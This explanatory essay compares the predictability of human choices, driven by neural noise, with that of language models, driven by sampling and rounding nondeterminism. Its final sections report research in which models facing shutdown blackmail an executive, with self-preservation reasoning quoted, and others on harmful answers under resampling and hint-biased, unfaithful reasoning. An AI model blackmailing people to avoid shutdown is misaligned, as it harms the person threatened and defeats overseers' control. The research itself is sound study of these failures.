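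If each of the 28 extra spikes caused another 28, there would be 17 million extra spikes after five steps. This doesn't happen, because some of the extra spikes excite other neurons and others inhibit them, so their effects increasingly cancel out. But the pattern of which neurons fire, and when, soon differs from what it would have been. London and colleagues estimated that, as a result, each neuron's voltage continually fluctuates at random by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, unrelated to anything the animal senses. Only a large, fast change in voltage could produce a precisely timed spike despite these fluctuations. They found changes fast enough for one-millisecond precision only about once every three hours per neuron. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in average firing rates across many neurons, which a few stray spikes barely affect.

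The experiment measured sensitivity, which is different from randomness. A circuit that follows fixed rules exactly can still turn a tiny difference in its starting state into a large one later. When Nolte and colleagues removed the randomness from their simulation and added one extra spike to one neuron, the activity still diverged, though more slowly. Sensitivity enlarges small differences, whether they come from chance at a synapse or from an input that nobody recorded.

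Monteforte and Wolf (2012), in *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, responded with a much simpler simulation. An earlier version, *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), describes networks of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons that inhibit one another and involve no randomness. When Monteforte and Wolf nudged the network's state very slightly, the effect died away within tens of milliseconds and the network returned to its original path. When they deleted a single spike, one extra spike elsewhere compensated almost at once, so the average firing rate hardly changed. However, the detailed pattern of activity usually moved onto a different path and kept getting further from the original.

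They picture each path as running through the middle of a narrow tube. A disturbance that stays inside the tube dies out, while one that leaves it grows exponentially. For a disturbance of size ε, the probability of leaving is

*P* = 1 − exp(−ε/ε₀),

where ε₀ is the tube's typical radius. A disturbance one-tenth as large as the radius escapes about 10% of the time, and one three times as large escapes 95% of the time. The tubes also get narrower as networks grow. With 100 times as many neurons, each receiving the same number of connections, the radius is one-tenth as large.

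So the model offers some protection against very small disturbances, but usually not against the loss of a whole spike. One spike can redirect the model's detailed activity, which is consistent with the conclusion of London and colleagues. The model's average firing rate can nevertheless stay almost unchanged. This matters for prediction because a choice might depend only on averages.

London and colleagues acknowledged that anesthesia might have affected some of their results, and later experiments have used awake mice. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, researchers used patterned light to make single neurons in the visual cortex fire, and watched between 100 and 300 neighbors through a microscope. Excitation spread quickly and widely from the stimulated neuron. Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*,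 then stimulated groups of up to 16 neurons. The response grew less than proportionally with the number of spikes, so more spikes did not set off an ever-larger cascade. The researchers could also increasingly identify the stimulated group from the surrounding activity. This is hard to reconcile with London and colleagues' view that the activity can't preserve which extra spike changed it. Because the stimulation left a readable trace, its effect was not pure noise, at least for a short time.

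### Variation with a cause that nobody recorded

Neurons respond much more consistently when researchers control their inputs. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* (Masquelier, 2013) describes experiments in which researchers isolated single neurons from their usual inputs and repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current. The neurons fired almost the same spikes each time, with a precision of a millisecond or better, even though their ion channels open and close randomly. Simple models with no randomness could predict the spikes accurately.

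The variation in a working brain must therefore come mostly from the input neurons receive, where even a little variation can have a large effect. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured neurons' voltages while an animal's visual system responded to repeated images. The voltages varied little from one repetition to the next, but firing rates varied a lot, because a neuron fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a rise from 9.9 to 10.1 is enough to produce a spike.

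Masquelier argues that most of the variation in inputs comes from factors such as attention, alertness and expectation, which experimenters rarely control. Neurons tend to vary together, whereas random events at separate synapses should be largely independent. The variation can last for tens of seconds, much longer than an ion channel stays open, and it drops when an animal pays attention. Because a neuron needs about 50 inputs at once to fire, independent errors at its synapses should also mostly average out.

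This is a good case that unrecorded causes play a large role, but it isn't conclusive. Injecting current directly into a neuron bypasses its synapses, where Nolte and colleagues found the most important randomness. The argument from averaging is also inconclusive for circuits where neurons feed back on each other, because these circuits can amplify small random events and spread the effects to many neurons. Masquelier accepts that intrinsic randomness may matter in those circuits.

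Hires and colleagues tested the idea in 21 mice that were making decisions. They trained the mice to find a pole with a single whisker and report its position by licking or not licking. A camera filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames per second, so the team knew when each touch happened, how fast the whisker was moving and how far it bent. They recorded one neuron at a time with a pipette, so they didn't have to work out which cell produced each spike. Most recordings came from layer 4, the part of the cortex where touch signals first arrive.

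They measured variability with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its average. It is 0 if a neuron always fires the same number of spikes, and 1 for a Poisson process, in which spikes arrive at random with no influence on each other.

| How the team counted spikes in layer 4 | Average Fano factor |
|---|---|
| Over the whole period when the pole was in reach | 6.57 |
| In 38-millisecond windows placed at random | 1.59 |
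| In 38-millisecond windows after touches | 1.37 |
| In 10-millisecond windows after touches | 0.73 |
| In the same short windows, comparing only similar touches | 0.54 |

Most of this drop, from 6.57 to 1.59, appeared as soon as the team counted spikes in short windows, even random ones, so tracking the whisker accounts for only part of it. The last two figures are the lowest the team found as it slid the window along, which makes them look slightly better. The touch responses were well below 1, the value for chance firing, which is the more important comparison.

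A low Fano factor still doesn't mean that a predictor could forecast each response. Suppose a neuron fires one spike after 70% of touches and none after the rest. Its Fano factor is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the lowest possible for that average, but a weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time has the same Fano factor. Most of the neurons came close to the minimum for their average, so they rarely fired extra spikes, but it remains unclear why some touches produced no spike.

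A group of neurons can make up for these misses. When Hires and colleagues combined their recordings into simulated groups, 15 neurons were enough to detect 95% of touches. In layer 5, which receives signals from many other areas, only 24% of spikes closely followed touches, compared with 71% in layer 4. Hires and colleagues suspect that recording all the inputs would explain the other layer 5 spikes too, but nobody has done so.

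### From noisy neurons to whole choices

None of these experiments measured how random a human choice is. A touch on a whisker is strong, sudden and happens at a known time, whereas the woman in the scanner presses a button when she feels like it, with no outside cue to choose one side or the other. Nolte and colleagues' simulation suggests that this difference matters. When they gave it realistic touch signals, some neurons fired at nearly the same moments in every run, even though the simulation still included randomness. Activity without an outside signal remained much less repeatable.

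Randomness also affects a choice more when the person's preference is weak. Let *d* be the strength of someone's preference for option A over option B at the moment of prediction, and let σ be the typical size of the random influences that arrive between then and the choice. If those influences follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing A is Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The probability is 50% when *d* is zero, 84% when *d* equals σ, and 99.9% when *d* is three times σ. Even a predictor who knew the preference exactly could do no better than always name the likelier option. The same person's choice between two suppliers could therefore be almost perfectly predictable when one charges twice as much as the other, but unpredictable when their prices match. Experiments that ask people to press either of two equivalent buttons study the least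 predictable kind of choice.

Small random events can affect behavior. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents could detect a burst of spikes that researchers triggered in a single neuron. But in most choices, a few extra spikes may change the pattern of activity without changing the outcome.

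The size of σ for a real decision is unknown, and it can't be measured by repeating trials. A person who faces the same choice again is a little more tired, remembers the last answer and may be thinking about something else. The variation between trials therefore combines intrinsic randomness with all the unrecorded changes in state, and can only put an upper limit on the randomness. Separating the two would require rerunning the decision from the same state. In the simulation, the detailed activity retained no information about its starting point after less than half a second, so exact spike patterns seven seconds before a press are unlikely to determine which button the person presses. A slower influence, such as a habit of alternating sides, could easily last that long.

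### Recording a number by copying it

Recording a language model's activations adds almost no error. An activation is a number in a computer's memory, and a developer records it by copying it. The developer doesn't have to infer it from blood flow or a glowing protein, and knows exactly which part of the model it came from. Rounding the numbers to save space can introduce small errors, but saving them in full avoids this. The reliability in the attenuation formula is then 1, so a true correlation of 0.8 between an activation and a later choice appears as 0.8 in the recordings. A probe on that activation will still make mistakes that don't come from measurement error, some of them perhaps because the model's tokens are drawn at random.

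## Where chance enters a language model, and how it can be removed

A language model's only deliberate randomness comes after its layers have processed the context, in a short step where ordinary software picks the next token. The way computers round numbers also causes some accidental variation.

### From scores to a token

The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A score can be any positive or negative number. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

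*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example in which a customer-service agent has four options, each treated as a single token for simplicity:

| Option | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 2 |
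|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The temperature sets how evenly probability is spread across the tokens, with lower values favoring the highest-scoring token more heavily. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one.

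To draw a token, the software uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number called the seed. In the simplest method, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the generator's next number. At a temperature of 1, the segment for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637, and the segment for escalating runs from 0.637 to 0.839. If the generator produces 0.71, the agent escalates the case.

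Most serving software uses a quicker method that gives the same probabilities, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes. The method uses the seed to generate a separate random number for each token, multiplies these numbers by the temperature, adds them to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total.

### What has to match for an exact replay

Since the generator follows fixed rules, the whole process does too:

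output = *G*(weights, context, sampling settings, seed, numerical environment).

The sampling settings include the temperature and any rule for discarding tokens. The numerical environment consists of the chips, the software and the order in which they do the arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal show why the output must repeat when all five match. Two copies of the model start with the same context, so they compute the same probabilities. Their random number generators produce the same number, so they pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its context, so the contexts still match, and the same is true for every later token.

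*EigenAI* (2026) describes a test of this on two machines with the same type of chip, a fixed seed and identical software. A digital fingerprint of the prompt, scores and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs.

The context can be harder to match than it looks, because it includes text the user didn't type. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that one model's standard template inserts today's date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of the outputs differ, which looked like a hardware effect. Any web pages an agent reads must match too.

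### Why answers differ at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, the software draws no random numbers, so the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) traces most of this variation to rounding.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes its scores.

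The order of addition changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. With a small batch, the software may split each sum among several processors to keep them all busy, then combine the partial results, whereas with a large one it may give an entire sum to one processor. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the rounding in your answer, although none of their text enters your request. Engineers often blamed the chip's many processors for finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

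All the requests a server receives and how it groups them determine its output, but each user knows only their own request. The other requests and the grouping are therefore unrecorded causes, in the sense used earlier for the brain.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), at temperature 0 and with each answer 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers, ending just after Feynman's birth date (May 11, 1918) and just before his birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

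Thinking Machines then replaced the routines that do the additions with versions that add in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a much smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new routines. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard software.

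### When rounding changes a token

Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one such case to the 280th token of an answer, where a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5. This is the smallest possible change at that size in the 16-bit number format they used, but it put another token in first place. Batching is the main source of variation, but this change happened with no other requests in the batch, because one of the chip's standard routines gave slightly different results from run to run. Turning off that routine solved the problem.

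Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur by recording the gap between the top two tokens' scores at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so small numerical differences would not change most tokens. At about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1. A gap of 0.1 would give the two tokens probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5% if there were no others. Switching to a different type of chip typically changed the gap by about 0.06 in the usual 16-bit format.

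They also found that for small gaps, the number of near-ties is roughly proportional to the size of the gap. Making the rounding error ten times smaller therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement removes them all.

One changed token affects every later token, because the model continues from different text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three smaller models at a temperature of 0, varying only the batch size or number format. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the first token of 2.1% of answers, and by the 20th token, 25% of answers had diverged. With 32-bit numbers, which have smaller rounding errors, changing the batch size changed none of the answers.

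A different word often leaves the meaning intact, but an agent's words can be instructions, so a different word can change what the agent does. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that called for using a software tool. Changing the shape of the batch changed the model's tool instruction for two of the requests.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Using one order of addition for every batch slows the server, even for users who don't need repeatable answers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that this reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 24% to 36% in most of their tests, and *CoRun* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 74%.

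Gond and colleagues instead generate quickly and check afterwards. The server writes several dozen tokens in the ordinary way, then runs them through the model again in a batch that always has the same shape, which fixes the order of addition. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the second pass's choice, discards the rest and continues generating.

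The checking method works because mismatches are rare. In one test, a server handled 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. It produced 931 tokens per second with no safeguards, 415 when it used the fixed order for every request, and 911 with the checking method.

Qi and colleagues (November 2026) set the shape of the batch in advance by padding requests to standard lengths. The ordinary routines then do the same additions each time, whatever the other requests contain. In their tests, two runs of the same request, batched with different requests, agreed 53% of the time under ordinary batching and every time with their method. The method added less than 1% to the running time in one widely used software package and 5% to 7% in another. The guarantee holds only for a particular combination of model, batch size, chip and software setup.

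Besides other users' requests, a server's output can depend on whether it reads a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses work saved from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore define determinism for the whole system. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator must get exactly the same scores at every position, however the server schedules its work. They tested the "deterministic" modes of two popular serving programs against this definition. Most of these modes passed every test on one model, but on another model all of them failed at least some tests of every kind.

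Qin and colleagues built their own serving program and used automated tools to prove that it meets the definition, assuming that the chip and the software that translates code for it work as specified. The program also passed all 5,488 of their tests on seven models. The proof covers one fixed setup and doesn't guarantee that two types of chip will produce the same output.

Getting different types of chip to produce the same output is harder because each type divides up the sums differently, and their specialized multiplication circuits round in ways that the manufacturer hasn't documented. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia chip at a temperature of 0. Between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips, depending on the model and the set of problems.

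Their remedy is to do the model's largest multiplications in a fixed order, using basic instructions whose results a published standard specifies to the last digit. This removed every difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, the output for one problem still differed because of a near-tie and a part of the calculation whose order they hadn't fixed, though the final answer was the same on all three chips.

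Even on a single chip, two interchangeable routines can round differently. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) made two such routines agree for models that store their weights as small whole numbers. These models multiply results by scaling factors to return them to ordinary size, and Chen restricted the factors to powers of two. Computers work in binary, so multiplying by a power of two normally needs no rounding.

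### Predicting with and without the seed

Suppose that the agent buying printer paper will choose supplier A with probability 0.9 and supplier B with probability 0.1. How well someone can predict the order depends on what they have:

- **The seed and matching arithmetic.** This predictor can replay the draw exactly and is right every time.
- **Only the probability.** The best strategy is always to name A, which is right 90% of the time.
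- **One independent run.** This predictor runs a copy of the agent once with a different seed and names whatever it chooses. The copy and the original both choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The prediction is right 82% of the time.

The independent run is a less accurate predictor than the known probability because the copy sometimes outputs B, the less likely supplier, and the predictor then names B. In general, if the probability of A is *p*, knowing *p* gives an accuracy of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, while one independent run gives *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

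| Probability of A | Seed and matching arithmetic | Probability only | One independent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When each supplier has a probability of 0.5, a predictor without the seed can only guess, even if it understands the weights perfectly. The probability is also harder to estimate than the example suggests. Each draw can change the reasoning that the agent writes before it names a supplier, so the predictor may need many runs.

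A predictor with the right seed but slightly different arithmetic loses a little accuracy. If rounding moves the boundary between A and B from 0.900 to 0.901, the choice changes only when the generator's number falls between the two, which happens on average once in a thousand draws. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when two parties shared a seed but their arithmetic could differ. But they compared each token given the same preceding text, whereas a predictor running ahead of the agent has to continue from its own tokens. If 99% of tokens match and the mismatches are independent, the predictor has about a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. The predicted order may still be correct, since different reasoning can lead to the same supplier.

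The developer can also make the choice less random by lowering the temperature. If the choice depends on a single token, and the two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the 0.9 to about 0.988, and lowering it to 0 makes that option certain. Two equally likely options stay at 50% each at any temperature above 0, and at 0 rounding may determine which is chosen. Changing the temperature also changes the agent, so a prediction made at a temperature of 0 can be wrong about an agent that later runs at 1.

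Outsiders usually have less control. A supplier who downloads the same open-weight model doesn't get the buyer's seed with it. OpenAI has offered customers a seed setting but describes it as a "best effort" that doesn't guarantee the same output. OpenAI also changes the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year.

Chance in a language model is added by a known piece of software that can save every number it uses, but nobody can record or repeat all the random events at a brain's synapses. A developer can also choose the seed before the agent starts, and so know the outcome of every draw in advance. If the server instead picks a new seed when the request arrives, a predictor who has to commit earlier can only give the probability of each choice.

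### Recomputing activations afterwards

Saving every activation takes a lot of storage, so researchers often keep only the text and recompute the activations later. They feed the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating it again token by token. This pass may use different software, batch sizes or number formats from the original run, and so produce slightly different activations.

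Even with the same serving software, a model's scores for the same text can rarely match exactly. Qin and colleagues compared the scores from ordinary generation with those from a second pass over the same text. In the standard mode of one popular serving program, 53 of 384 sets of scores were identical for one model, and 5 of 384 for another.

These differences add a small amount of measurement noise. Khatri found that changing the batch size in the 16-bit format typically changed the activations by about 1%. If the errors were 1% as large as the activation's normal variation, the reliability in the attenuation formula would fall from 1 to about 0.9999.

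Khatri also trained probes to classify movie reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, then compared the classifications between runs. When the probes read activations from the prompt, fewer than 0.1% of classifications changed. At the 20th generated token, 0.15% changed if the two runs had generated the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked, but 12.9% changed if their tokens had diverged.

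Researchers should therefore save the agent's actual tokens and recompute the activations from those. If they generate the text again, they may probe different reasoning from that which led to the order. Even with the same tokens, a probe's verdict may change, especially when its output is close to the threshold. Khatri's probes had easy tasks, with accuracies of up to 99%. A probe that has to distinguish between two almost equally attractive suppliers might change its verdict more often.

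## Copying a system and running it again

If the agent has ordered its printer paper from supplier A, whether it would make the same choice again depends on what the developer repeats.

In a repeated trial, the agent gets a second request for paper while the first order is still in its context. The task is the same, but the agent's state has changed, and it may now stay with supplier A because the first delivery went well. In a rerun, the developer restores the original context and lets the software draw new random numbers. An exact replay restores the context, the random seed and the arithmetic, so the agent places the same order every time. In a counterfactual run, the developer restores the original state but changes one thing, such as the delivery date in supplier B's quote, and checks whether the order changes.

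Experimenters can repeat a trial with the same person, but the person's brain changes between trials. People tire, remember earlier trials and become more or less alert, and their synapses change strength with use. Rest reduces fatigue but doesn't erase memories, and no known procedure returns a brain to an earlier state.

Suppose a volunteer presses left in 50 of 100 trials. Each press may have been random, with even odds of left or right, or the brain's state may have determined each press well in advance, with half of those states leading to left. Both explanations fit the count. But 100 reruns from one saved state would give about 50 left presses if the presses are random, and either 100 or none if the state determines them.

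Researchers who study people can approximate a counterfactual run by showing a changed price to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' choices. This estimates the average effect of the price change, but it can't show whether the change altered a particular person's choice, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment with both prices.

### Whether physics forbids an exact copy of a person

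Better instruments might overcome some of these obstacles, but a limit set by physics would apply to any instrument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a limit in a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, and returned to it in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes Aaronson's thought experiment, the Prediction Game, in which a computer tries to predict a person's choices. The computer needs a scan of the person's brain to set up its model, but quantum mechanics rules out a perfect scan.

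The argument goes roughly like this:

1. No machine can copy an unknown quantum state.
2. Particles in unknown quantum states affect the brain.
3. The brain can amplify these tiny effects until they tip a decision.
4. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the unknown states.
5. Therefore, no predictor can give well-calibrated probabilities for a person's choices, far enough ahead, without measurements that would fundamentally change the person. Digital programs have no such protection.

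"Well-calibrated" means that the choices a predictor rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

The theorem that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state has a short proof. Any two quantum states have an overlap *s*, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. The overlap between two possible states of an isolated system never changes. A copying machine would turn one particle into two in the same state, and the overlap between two such pairs is *s* × *s*, so the machine can work only if *s* = *s*², which is true only for 0 and 1. It can therefore copy different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable, like the ones and zeros in a computer file.

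A measurement generally reveals only part of a quantum state and disturbs the rest, so measuring the state first doesn't make an exact copy possible. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to another place, but it destroys the original. So even with perfect technology, a predictor couldn't leave the woman in the scanner intact and also have an exact duplicate of her to run ahead of time.

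Critics of the essay reply that predicting someone takes much less precision than this. Aaronson accepts that they could be right. The brain may have what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", in which neurons either fire or don't and the quantum detail beneath them is irrelevant noise. The theorem would matter if a copy had to be accurate down to the molecules, but not if it needed only this digital information, which can be copied. Aaronson also distinguishes a "pretty good" likeness of someone from a new instance of that person. The difference might matter to someone about to step into a teleporter, but a likeness could be enough for prediction, since it could make the same choice without being the same person.

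Nolte and colleagues' simulation of rat cortex suggests that a copy without the molecular detail would soon stop matching the original's exact spikes. But it could still share the original's strong preference for the cheaper supplier, and so make the same choice.

Aaronson suggests that particles whose states have been unknown since shortly after the Big Bang could affect human decisions. They would enter the skull and interact with the sodium channels that control whether neurons fire, and a butterfly effect would amplify these small changes until they affected a decision. The amplification is plausible, since London and colleagues found that the effects of one extra spike can spread far. But heat constantly disturbs the same channels, and nobody has traced a human choice to a particle of this kind.

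The claim about probabilities is the most doubtful. Aaronson agrees that ordinary quantum randomness isn't enough for the argument, because physics gives the probability of each outcome once someone knows the starting state. He relies instead on starting states that nobody knows, which he says create Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty that no one can put a number on. Weather forecasters don't know the exact state of the atmosphere either, yet they can give well-calibrated chances of rain because they can check thousands of old forecasts against the weather that followed. If forecasts from a coarse copy of a brain were equally well calibrated, the unknown particles would be acting as ordinary noise, and the argument's conclusion would be false.

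The essay also considers a digital AI that takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If uncopyable states make a person unpredictable, the gerbil should make the AI unpredictable too, which seems a silly reason to class the AI with people. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is separable from the program. A developer can copy the program without the gerbil and work out what it would do with any numbers the gerbil might supply, whereas a brain may have no such boundary between its noise and its thinking. The same reply applies to a server that takes its seeds from a physical noise source, since the software can save the seeds as they arrive.

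An exact rerun of a living person may be impossible in principle. There is much less reason to rule out a copy good enough to predict most of the person's choices. The known obstacles to making one are practical, though enormous.

### A brain that runs on a computer

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of working brain model that someone might build on a computer. Both match the original's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions. A simulation can do this by any means, while an emulation does it by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail.

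One example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

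A simulation is therefore reliable only when the new choice resembles the old ones. A supplier could train a small model on the paper buyer's past orders and predict routine purchases well, but wrongly predict the buyer's order the first time a strike closes the port. A copy of the buyer's weights and context doesn't have this weakness because it runs the same computation as the original, even in unfamiliar situations.

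An emulated brain, if one existed, could be copied and rerun like an AI because its whole state would be a set of stored numbers. Researchers could save that state before a choice, restart it 1,000 times without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts, and fix the seed for any randomness they had built in. They could do this even if Aaronson is right about people, because the builders can't copy unknown quantum states into the emulation and would have to leave them out or replace them with computed noise. Perfect predictions of an emulation's choices would therefore not prove that anyone could have predicted the choices of the person it was based on.

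To map a brain's synapses, researchers currently fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometers thick and image each slice. A person whose brain was copied this way would be dead, so the emulation would have no future choices of theirs to predict. Predicting a living person's choices would require a scan that leaves them unharmed, and even then the person and the emulation would have different experiences from that moment on. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large computer clusters have approached the size of a human brain, but only with simplified neurons.

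### Estimating a probability by rerunning

Aaronson calls today's AI "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". For a predictor, the most direct use of this is to count. If an agent chooses supplier A with probability *p*, and the developer reruns it *n* times, the share of runs that end in A will typically differ from *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When *p* is 0.9, 100 reruns give an error of about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 reruns give about 0.3. Halving the error takes four times as many reruns.

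A predictor who only has to name the likelier supplier needs far fewer reruns. Predicting the majority choice of three reruns raises accuracy from 82% for a single run to 88%, and using five raises it to 89%, close to the 90% possible without the seed. Further reruns add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the random draw. If *p* is 0.51, it takes about 10,000 reruns to be reasonably sure which supplier is likelier, and knowing this improves on a blind guess by only one percentage point.

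Reruns also reveal choices that a single run almost never shows. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They took one answer to each request at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1, and had another program judge whether each answer was harmful.

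| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on one answer per request, but they differ when judged on 10,000. The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judging program. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, those mistakes alone would give about 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" answer. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B scored well below that, so the program's error rate on their answers must have been lower, but even a lower rate could account for part of the increase.

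### Changing one sentence and running the rest again

Counterfactual runs can help show why a model made a choice. The reasons a model writes down before it acts may not have influenced that choice. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasons affect what happens next.

They used a fictional scenario in which a model learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and also that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The team collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence, they kept everything before it, had the model write the rest again 100 times, and sorted the outcomes into six groups, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. They then compared the outcomes with and without the sentence, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets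 of probabilities:

*D* = Σₖ *q*′ₖ log(*q*′ₖ/*q*ₖ),

where *q*ₖ is the share of runs that end in outcome *k* when the sentence is present, and *q*′ₖ is the share when it is absent. *D* is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

Removing a sentence once often isn't enough, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it came back, counted the removals, and calculated *D* from the runs in which it never returned.

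Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to eliminate, taking about one to four removals. They also hardly affected the outcome, with a *D* of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail were 50%, a *D* of 0.002 would mean a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had a larger effect.

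Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is mostly rationalization after the fact. This is reasonable, but the experiment removed only the sentences about survival. The news of the shutdown stayed in the model's context, where it could still affect the activations and therefore the choice without appearing in the written reasoning.

To have much effect, the replacement text also has to be something the model might have written at that point. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other models, barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences expressing the same kind of doubt or caution, but drawn from the model's own possible continuations, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A developer who tries one handwritten edit and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the idea it expresses doesn't affect the model's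 choice.

Another of their experiments studied how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning never mentions the hint. The team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and found 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so a predictor looking for one decisive sentence would usually not find one.

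This method needs choices that vary between runs. If a model gives the same answer in all 100 runs, removing a sentence may weaken its preference without changing any answer. For a study of how a model screens résumés, Macar and colleagues picked a model whose answers were inconsistent, with an average of 46% in favor of an interview.

Similar experiments work on agents. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a thought that contradicts it, then running the agent again from there. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned to an agent at some step, keeps the record of everything earlier, and lets the agent continue with the other nine. Repeating this for every document at every step shows which documents the agent's later actions depended on.

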